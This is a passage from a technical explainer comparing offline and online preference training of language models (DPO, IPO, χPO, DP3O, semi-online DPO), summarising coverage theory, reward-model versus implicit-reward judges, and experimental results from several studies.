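Poor coverage multiplies the number of samples offline training needs for each gain in precision, whereas on-policy training needs extra samples mainly at the start. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) contains an earlier result of this kind, a two-stage sampling scheme in which coverage adds to the number of samples instead of multiplying it. Kim and colleagues call the difference in overhead exponential, but in the table the on-policy advantage levels off at a factor of about 62, which is coverage/R².

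The improvement comes from a feedback loop between the policy and its data. Any method that begins by sampling from the starting model needs a first batch large enough to make up for that model's poor coverage. After the update, the policy is closer to the target, so its responses vary more in the ways that matter and the next batch is more informative. In the simplified model, the coverage coefficient, which is higher when coverage is worse, is at most e^(2r) at a distance r from the target. That limit is about 3,000 at a distance of 4, 55 at 2 and 7 at 1.

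The same thing happens in the three-response example if C is actually the best response. At first, about one pair in 500 includes C, but this rises to about one in ten once a few wins have raised its probability to 5%.

The omitted constants are large. When β is 1/R, the batch size the theorem requires includes a factor of about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features. The table therefore shows how the requirements grow, but it is unsuitable for planning a labelling budget.

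More importantly, the theorem assumes that every round uses new labels drawn from the raters' true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels come from another source, the policy converges to that source's preferences. A judge fitted to the old comparisons would supply its own guesses about C, and more rounds would bring the policy closer to those guesses. The theorem therefore supports collecting new feedback, but it doesn't show that a fixed judge can replace that feedback.

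Their experiments test the theorem less directly than they seem to. On summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off and then got worse after its first epoch. A reward model supplied all the labels, but the on-policy run used five batches of them, while the offline run used one batch five times. The result fits the theory, but part of the gain may come from having more labels.

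### Does real training go wrong this way?

In the three-response example, ordinary training would end up near P if the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response and gradient descent started from the reference model. Each update would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was three times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.749, 0.250 and 0.0009. Song and colleagues prove that policies like Q fit the data, but not that gradient descent reaches them.

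In a neural network, however, the responses share parameters, so an update on A and B also changes the probability of C. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting those errors. Song and colleagues ran DPO on 500 responses that shared no features, and the average probability of the half missing from the data still rose. Plain gradient descent on separate scores would have lowered it slightly, so the optimisation details presumably matter too.

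Moving probability to unseen responses can also be what a developer wants. Suppose three explanations of the tides contain no examples, one example and two examples, and the reference model writes them equally often. Raters have compared only the first two, and they prefer one example to none by 2 points. If the policy's implicit reward rises linearly, by 2 points per example, then at β = 1 the policy gives the unseen explanation with two examples a probability of 87%, and both of the explanations that raters saw become less likely. The update is the same whether readers would like two examples better or find the second one tedious.

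Song and colleagues prove that DPO can find the best response in this way even when the data don't include it. They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each, using 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and online RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Both methods succeeded because the rewards were linear in the features and the 50 compared responses varied in all 16 directions. This kind of variation is a more useful measure of a dataset's coverage than the number of responses. No dataset contains every good response, but its responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and whatever else the policy is likely to change.

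Experiments with language models show the pattern that the coverage argument predicts. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked it as it moved away from the reference model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Held-out comparisons come from the same stored responses as the training data, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how the probabilities of other responses have changed. In their RLHF run with GRPO, a relative of PPO, the reward score and the win rate rose together. But at similar, small KL divergences from the reference model, before DPO's decline, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO. Learning directly from the human labels seems to have been an advantage close to the reference model, where the data cover what the policy writes.

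Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch between model and data. They started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions and ran DPO on a safety dataset written by other models. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, 71.8% of its answers were safe after DPO. The extra fine-tuning also taught safe answers directly, so better coverage can't explain all of the improvement.

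DPO failed most severely in their competitive programming experiment, where they trained on stored correct and incorrect programs. The supervised model had solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and often produced meaningless snippets. We would expect this if training had moved probability to text outside the data, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Tang and colleagues tested coverage more directly by training an offline method on responses generated by an online run.

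### Offline methods that allow for missing data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* whether the data or the algorithm is at fault. The comparisons contain no information about response C, and no algorithm can supply it. But an algorithm can avoid C because that information is missing. In reinforcement learning, this approach is called pessimism, and it means scoring each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data.

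One way to do this is to subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyses such an algorithm. When each response has a separate reward, the penalty is proportional to one over the square root of the response's reference probability, so it is about 25 times as large for C as for A.

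Pessimism weakens the coverage requirement. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that an algorithm with no protection against overestimation typically needs data that cover every policy it might choose. Under single-policy coverage, a pessimistic algorithm is guaranteed to do at least as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is enough for their algorithm, but that the number of samples must still grow with the coverage factor when the penalty is a KL divergence. For some stricter penalties, which penalize departures from the reference model more heavily, the number of samples needed does not depend on the coverage factor.

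Huang and colleagues achieve pessimism with a small change to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It also clips the margin. The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows with z rather than log z. This penalty suits the problem because a small χ² divergence, unlike a small KL divergence, limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference model.

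Suppose a learned reward wrongly scores C one point higher than A and B. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces C 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.9% of the time under χPO's penalty.

Huang and colleagues also construct a case with four responses. In one version, the reference model produces a decent response, worth half a point, 50% of the time and a worthless one 40% of the time. It produces each of two rare responses 5% of the time, one worth a full point and the other worth nothing. Ten sampled pairs miss both rare responses about 12% of the time, and a learner may then mistake the worthless rare response for the excellent one. If it does, at β = 0.1, DPO's policy produces the worthless rare response 94% of the time and averages 0.03 points, far below the reference model's 0.30. χPO's policy produces it 26% of the time and averages 0.36. A larger β would protect DPO from this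 mistake but keep it too close to the reference model to learn much. Adding a supervised term to DPO, the remedy for falling likelihoods, also fails in a version of this construction.

Huang and colleagues then compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table shows win rates against a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
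|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small, so here it reduced the harm from poor settings but did not improve the best result. χPO also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05.

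The guarantee for χPO assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can rely on single-policy coverage alone. Even where the guarantee holds, it only ensures a policy about as good as the best one the data cover. If C is the best response but the data only compare A with B, a pessimistic method will avoid C until someone compares it with one of them.

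## Why online sampling helps when the human labels are the same

A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons can run DPO on them directly, or fit a reward model to them and use it to label new responses from the policy. The second method usually produces a better policy, even though it uses no new human labels.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A reward model learns about the raters only from their stored comparisons, then labels new responses without further input from them. Each step can lose information about what the raters like but cannot add any. The new responses don't add any either, since the policy wrote them.

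Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, and both training runs reach their optimum. Both runs then maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward function. The best policy for that function under the KL penalty is the one whose implicit reward equals it, which DPO has already found. This result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. It does not apply in the setting of Song and colleagues' coverage theorems, because they assume bounded scores for the reward model but not for DPO.

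Real training must therefore violate at least one of these conditions. Labelled samples might make the optimiser's problem easier without adding information, just as filling in a few more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even though the clues already fix its solution. Or a reward model and a policy might learn different things from the same comparisons, even if each could in principle represent what the other has learned.

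### The gap at equal KL divergence

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared offline and online training on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. For each task, they fitted a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to the human comparisons, then used it in place of the raters, first to relabel the stored pairs. In the offline runs, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online runs used the same loss, but the policy generated both responses and a second preference model picked the winner. This second model also had 770 million parameters and was fitted to the relabelled pairs. To evaluate each policy, they used the golden model to compare its responses with those of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

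They plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy may win more often just by moving further from it. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same divergence, online training generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though by less on harmlessness and chat. Unequal tuning can't explain this advantage, since the offline results pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting throughout. But the golden model always labels a given pair the same way, so the labels lacked the disagreement found among real raters.

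### Five explanations and their tests

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations. The most obvious is coverage, meaning that a changing policy produces a wider range of responses than a stored dataset contains. To test this, they saved every labelled pair from an online run. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the run, since the starting model and every update are the same. They then shuffled the pairs, which changed their order but not their coverage. Training on the shuffled pairs was generally little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where it came close to the online result.

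A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs apparently need to come from a policy near the current one, but not necessarily the current one itself. This is compatible with the coverage theorems, because good coverage may be necessary but not sufficient for offline training to succeed.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because the stored responses were too poor. They had the final online policy write both responses in each pair, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the policy that wrote them was far better. They also tried pairing responses from different stages of an online run. Pairs from the starting model and step 800 worked about as well as the original data, but pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 worked badly. Closeness to the starting model helped most, and a larger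 contrast between the two responses did little by itself.

That finding may not carry over to current models, since Olmo 3 improved when trained on high-contrast pairs written by other models. Still, a developer choosing between datasets can use a little compute to check how probable the responses in each are under the starting model.

The third explanation was that separate preference models are better classifiers than policies. A policy can act as a classifier by ranking two responses according to their implicit rewards. On the training pairs, the preference models reached 70–90% accuracy, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on the online policy's responses, though their accuracy fell as that policy moved away from the stored data.

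However, training a policy to classify preference pairs more accurately doesn't seem to make it write better responses. Among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet they classified the stored pairs correctly slightly less than half the time. An offline policy can improve its accuracy by making rejected responses even less likely, including ones it would rarely write anyway. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a study of semi-online training, similarly notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. In online training, the pairs keep changing, so the policy never finishes fitting one set, but each update shifts probability between responses it is currently likely to write.

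He et al. observed similarly low accuracy but attribute it partly to policies exploiting errors in the reward model. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons fell below 50% as their online policies moved away from the reference model. That explanation may be right for their runs, but low accuracy doesn't establish it. In Tang et al.'s experiments, online policies were also below 50%, yet they beat the offline policies when judged by the golden model.

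IPO and DPO both push two responses apart, so in a fourth test Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with plain supervised training on the winner of each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two datasets but not on chat. Under this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs matched online training, so coverage explains the difference much better than it did for IPO.

Finally, they enlarged the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters while keeping the same small preference model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed much faster on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in today's larger models than in the 770-million-parameter policy used for the main results.

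Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is itself important. Their experiments show fairly well that it matters when the pairs are sampled, at least for small models and contrastive losses. The experiments don't explain how the policy can learn something from labels derived entirely from the old comparisons that it couldn't learn from the comparisons themselves.

### When checking is easier than writing

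Swamy and colleagues propose that online sampling helps because, for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference known as a generation–verification gap. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check whether a finished path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn in every cell.

A language model is in a similar position. The reward model reads a complete response, but the policy must choose each token with all the possible continuations in view. If we ignore the reference model and set β to 1, the best policy scores a next token a, after the text s, by

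Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with s followed by a. The policy turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. A short, simple rule for r can produce a very complicated Q. DPO adjusts the token probabilities directly, so it has to learn something as complicated as Q from the comparisons.

They hypothesize that training the reward model tends to find a simple reward function. The reinforcement-learning stage then looks for the best policy for that function. The two stages therefore search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the stored comparisons for complicated and accidental reasons. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage finds its optimum exactly, and the resulting policy's implicit reward is simple,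 the result is the policy in the smaller set that best fits the comparisons. In this account, new samples are a practical way to compute the policy that the reward model implies, and they add no information about the raters.

The premise about simplicity needs evidence, because a reward model with billions of parameters can also represent very complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues found some evidence in experiments on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested how well reward models picked the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was not noticeably better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple, although it doesn't measure how complicated the best policy is.

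### Removing the difference

In their main experiment, Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both offline and online training. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons and had one extra linear layer. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 points higher for online training than for offline, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the number of comparisons varied. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO, and improved it more than a second offline epoch did.

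The policy wrote all of its summaries in one batch before training, so a gain doesn't require constant resampling. This fits the result that light shuffling is harmless. But taking the extremes of 25 summaries may also produce clearer pairs than the stored ones, so the two routes may differ in this way too.

Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations before settling on theirs. If new samples make learning easier, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier, adding more should help further, but nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts hardly changed the win rate. Another possibility was that reward models benefit more from varied data, but a round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy when all the training pairs came from the starting policy. A difference in the penalty for moving away from the reference model couldn't explain the gap either,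 because both routes used the DPO loss. In earlier work, HyPO's added KL penalty had not completely closed the gap.

If their hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when generation is no harder than verification. They tried this in two ways.

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, the policy has almost nothing to plan. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
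- **A reward that contains the answer.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge that has learned the reference summaries could simply copy them out, so writing a good summary is as easy as recognising one. Online training gave no improvement. A second offline epoch helped slightly, so the policy hadn't reached a ceiling.

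These are the most direct tests of the hypothesis, and both results fit it, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and the coverage account therefore also implies a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the prompt doesn't include the reference summary, so the reward model may have learned the metric badly. Its labels would then have been of little use, however easy generation was. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new samples would help to show whether this happened.

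The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, since these would determine the policy completely. The gap held steady at 10 to 12 points, though Swamy and colleagues think the dataset is probably far too small to show it closing.

### Explicit and implicit judges on the same data

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares two kinds of model for judging responses. The paper uses "explicit preference model" for a reward model with its own output layer, and "implicit preference model" for a DPO-trained policy that ranks responses by implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues trained both from the same supervised checkpoints, Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on the same single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset. A larger reward model based on Mistral-7B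 supplied the labels and later served as the ground truth.

The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones on held-out pairs, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. The second result matters more for online training, because picking out those responses is the judge's job there. However, the comparison was not perfectly equal. In the settings Zhang and colleagues list, the explicit model's learning rate is ten times as high as the policy's.

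They attribute the difference to the number of functions each model can fit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the explicit model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. One of their theorems bounds the average squared error of a fitted preference model, in a particular measure of distance, by 2 log(F/δ)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, F is the number of candidate functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a thousand candidate reward functions, a billion candidate policies and δ at 5%, fitting a policy would take about 2.4 times as many comparisons as fitting a reward function for the same guarantee. Neural networks don't come in finite lists like these, so the theorem only illustrates how searching a smaller set can save data. The account of Swamy and colleagues also depends on this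 saving.

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. Over three epochs, the implicit model memorised them almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. The explicit model had more than a billion trainable parameters behind its small output layer, so it presumably had the capacity to memorise them too. It may have failed because of how it trains more than because of what it can represent.

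### Does the implicit judge suffer from having to write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit reward models are often worse at judging responses. They dispute the explanation that a DPO policy must learn to write good responses before it can recognise them, and so struggles where writing is harder. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least 1 point above every incorrect one while, at β = 0.1, the probability of writing a correct response has grown by no more than a factor of 22,000. If the reference model is right once in a trillion attempts, the policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still write a correct response only once in about 45 million attempts.

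They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model classified 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. However, the policy behind the implicit model produced no valid routes.

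Razin and colleagues think implicit models are less accurate than explicit ones because they depend more on exact wording. Training an explicit model to score one response higher also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. An implicit model's update depends on which tokens the responses share, so it can lower the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response. The researchers trained both types to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then tested them on reworded statements. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

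In tests by Razin and colleagues with ordinary chat data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, explicit models again did better when the responses were paraphrased or translated. On a new subject, such as mathematics or code after training on chat, implicit models did equally well or better. The advantage of an explicit model may therefore depend on how the policy's samples differ from the stored responses. An explicit model should help if the samples mostly express familiar content in new words, but there is less reason to expect a benefit if they cover a new subject.

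This weakens part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, that the reward model is more accurate because a generator is difficult to learn. It doesn't refute their claim about the final policy. The Hamiltonian experiment is an extreme case of what Tang and colleagues found, since its policy classifies very well but writes very badly. A reward model might not fix that policy, because online training can reinforce a valid route only if the policy sometimes writes one.

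### DP3O: using the reward model without new responses

If online methods do better partly because they use a better judge, a developer should be able to get some of that advantage offline. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), which has three steps.

1. Fit an explicit preference model to the stored comparisons.
2. Use it to compute, for each stored pair, the probability p̂ that a rater would prefer the response labelled as the winner.
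3. Train the policy on the same pairs, with a target that combines this probability and the original label.

Let p be the policy's own predicted probability for the winner, which is σ applied to the DPO margin. The loss for one pair is

L_DP3O = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where t = α + (1 − α)p̂.

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the target t is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. At α = 0, the policy learns only from the preference model's probabilities.

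For example, suppose a rater chose the winner but the preference model gives it only a 70% chance. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the margin is 1.73. With the experiments' β of 0.05, that margin puts the two log-ratios about 35 nats apart. At α = 0 the target is 0.7, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, and the log-ratios are about 17 nats apart. If the margin grows past the point of lowest loss, the update reverses. DPO has no such stopping point, and IPO has the same one for every pair, while DP3O pushes hardest on the pairs about which the preference model is most confident.

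The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each win rate is the average of two comparisons, one with the supervised model's responses and one with the preferred responses in the dataset. The iterative methods ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts, and the policy generated eight responses per prompt.

| Method | Responses | Training signal | Average win rate | Hours |
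|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | Original labels | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | Stored | Original labels and explicit probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, implicit judge | New | Labels from the implicit model | 66.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO | New | Labels from the explicit model | 72.7% | 2.67 |
| Iterative DP3O | New | Probabilities from the explicit model | 74.3% | – |

DP3O gains 4.7 points on DPO and iterative DPO gains 9.4, so DP3O closes about half of the gap. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing it as matching iterative DPO. Against the dataset's preferred responses alone, it closes only about 40%. However, it takes 42% less time than iterative DPO and needs no text generation during training. It also beat a method that reached 64.6% by training the policy to reproduce the explicit model's scores instead of its probabilities. The labels in these comparisons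 contained no deliberate errors. When 30% of them are flipped, DP3O overtakes iterative DPO.

The benefit depends on the explicit model as well as the softer targets. The policy did worse when Zhang and colleagues took the probabilities from an implicit model instead. On larger models, DP3O improved modestly over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

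### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The table comes closest to separating the effect of sampling from the effect of judging. New responses added 3.5 points over DPO with an implicit judge and 6.3 points with probabilities from the explicit model, the difference between DP3O and its iterative version. The explicit model added 4.7 points on stored responses and 5.9 on new ones. Both factors seem to matter, and they may reinforce each other. The exact split means little, because the figures come from one model on 4,700 training prompts and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

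A combined explanation is plausible, in which the reward model learns a rule from the comparisons that generalises better than the policy's implicit reward, and sampling then applies that rule to the responses the policy is likely to write, where it affects behaviour most. DP3O applies the rule only to the stored pairs and gets part of the benefit.

Each account leaves something unexplained. If the simplicity of the reward were the only reason online sampling helps, the shuffled pairs of Tang and colleagues should have worked nearly as well as online training, since the same preference model had labelled the same responses. Being on-policy alone also doesn't easily explain why online training gave no improvement under ROUGE-L, or why the type of judge should matter so much.

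Results from He and colleagues suggest that neither factor always matters. They compared offline and online training using Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Offline DPO won 84.3% of comparisons with the supervised model, and online DPO won 81.7%. On UltraFeedback, the two versions of DPO were level at about 69%, while the online version of IPO was 2 points ahead of the offline version. Their own method scores the policy's samples with its implicit reward while continuing to train on the human comparisons, and it beat every alternative that used a separate reward model. A separate reward model therefore isn't essential, at least when the original comparisons stay in the training mix. These experiments differ from the earlier ones in the model, the tuning and the source of the labels, and nobody has isolated which difference removed the online advantage.

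A decisive experiment would vary the judge and the responses independently. The responses could be stored pairs, one batch from the starting model, or samples refreshed throughout training. An explicit and an implicit judge would label the same number of pairs from each source, and the resulting policies would be compared at equal KL divergence. A further condition would add random errors to the explicit judge's labels until it was only as accurate as the implicit judge on the policy's own samples. If the explicit judge's advantage disappeared, accuracy would explain that advantage. Any remaining difference between stored and refreshed responses would then be due to sampling.

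A different test could separate the two explanations for why explicit judges are better. A developer could paraphrase each stored response several times, keep the original label and train both judges on the enlarged set. If the problem is that the implicit judge depends on exact wording, it should then do about as well as the explicit one. If the problem is that it has to learn something as complicated as a policy, paraphrases should help it much less.

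## Generating new responses and labelling them with a fixed judge

A developer who can't pay for new human labels can still train on new responses by having a fixed judge label them. The developer must choose the judge, how often to update the model that writes the responses, how many responses to generate per prompt, and whether to update the reference model during training.

### One procedure, from offline to online

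Iterative, semi-online and online DPO are the same algorithm, but they refresh the generator at different intervals. The generator is a second copy of the policy, used only to produce responses. Let s be the number of policy updates between refreshes.

1. Make three copies of the starting model: the policy, the generator and the reference model.
2. Take a batch of prompts and have the generator write several responses to each.
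3. Have the judge score every response.
4. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and label the highest as chosen.
5. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Return to step 2 for the next batch. After every s updates, first copy the policy's weights into the generator.

At s = 1, the current policy generates every pair, which is online DPO. Semi-online DPO uses a larger s, and iterative DPO usually waits until the policy has trained on the whole set of prompts before updating the generator. If s is infinite, the generator never changes, which gives offline DPO on the starting model's own responses. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) illustrates, an interval of s = 4 produces batches that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 updates out of date. The average lag is (s − 1)/2 updates, or 4.5 at s = 10 and about 50 at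 s = 100.

Changing the policy's weights changes which responses it generates, but Guo and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient and treat each labelled pair as fixed. Online DPO therefore keeps DPO's simple loss. PPO has to estimate the effect because the weights influence its reward only through the responses.

Guo and colleagues credit iterative DPO to a 2023 paper by Xu, Lee and colleagues, which used a reward model to label the policy's responses. Their own method, online AI feedback, uses a large language model to compare two new responses at every step. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results to offset any bias towards the response that comes first.

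"Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback" trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with online DPO, using the largest as the judge. Human raters compared its responses with those of a model trained with offline DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8%, with ties for the rest. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and by 60% to 4% on harmlessness. But the offline runs used human labels and the online runs used labels from a much larger model, so the comparison changed the source of both the responses and the labels.

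### Meta's comparison of refresh intervals

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta kept the judge fixed and varied s. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored responses with Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model. For mathematics, they used problems from NuminaMath, and a program checked each final answer against the known one. They then paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, skipping problems where the responses were all correct or all incorrect.

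They also ran GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scores on Arena-Hard (another chat benchmark) and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The names in brackets are the models that judged the chat benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | MATH500 | NuminaMath |
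|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 21.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 38.2 | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | – | – | – | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 43.0 | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 54.3 | 58.1% | 38.8% |

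Offline DPO improved on the starting model everywhere, but refreshing the generator brought a further gain, and a large one in chat. How often it was refreshed mattered much less. On MATH500, the standard errors are a little over 1 point, which is too large to rank the four methods that refreshed the generator. In chat, s = 10 was close to s = 1 on AlpacaEval under both judges, but 7 points behind on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. That gap is larger than the margin of error, so the conclusion that semi-online training loses nothing is a little too strong.

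The offline run also trained on Llama's own responses, generated before training began, so they matched the policy at the first update. The study therefore shows the harm from continuing to train on the same responses as the policy changes, but not how a dataset written by people or other models would compare.

Repetition may also explain part of the gap in chat. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, a run of 1,500 updates goes through the prompts about 48 times. If the offline run reused its original pairs, it trained on the same 1,000 pairs on every pass, while the online run received new ones each time. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the harm from repetition by selecting the best checkpoint on held-out prompts. In mathematics a single pass takes about 4,000 updates, so repetition matters less there, and the gap was also smaller.

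### Length, entropy and the optimiser

In the same study, chat responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues left the training unchanged but chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. Guo and colleagues also found that models trained with online DPO wrote longer responses, though raters still preferred these models' responses to those from other methods when the lengths were similar.

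In mathematics, some runs failed in the opposite way, with responses collapsing to a very short length and rewards falling. At the start of training, Llama's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the chosen responses tended to be short. Answers then gradually lengthened in stable runs but kept getting shorter in unstable ones. The collapse was more likely when training moved quickly or the reference model stayed fixed.

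Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply in online and semi-online mathematics training, even while response length was stable. It did not fall in offline DPO, but the researchers measured entropy on the generator's responses, and the generator never changed in that run. Entropy fell less in chat training. The researchers tried adding a term to the loss that rewards high entropy, but this did not reliably keep entropy stable. Low entropy is a problem for this procedure because a policy that writes nearly the same response every time gives the judge little to choose between.

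DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser made this less common. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size plus epsilon. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ leaves the step at almost full size, so even tiny, noisy gradients move the weights. An epsilon of 10⁻⁴, which the researchers used for mathematics, cuts the step to about 9% of full size. Training then converges more slowly, but a higher learning rate can offset this.

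In offline DPO, a supervised term for the chosen response is used to counter falling likelihoods. Adding it brought no benefit here because the chosen responses had not lost much probability.

### How often to refresh the generator

A longer interval saves time because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel, without waiting for training. The longest workable interval seems to depend on the loss. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) compared several losses on summarisation and found that older samples generally gave worse results. Results worsened least with online DPO, and less with larger policies than with small ones.

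The difference comes from how each loss treats old samples. DPO trains on a labelled pair without adjusting for who wrote the responses. GRPO typically multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that with stale samples a few of these ratios become very large, so a handful of responses dominate the update. They measure this as a fall in effective sample size and lower the learning rate when it happens. With this method, training remained stable on samples up to 128 updates old.

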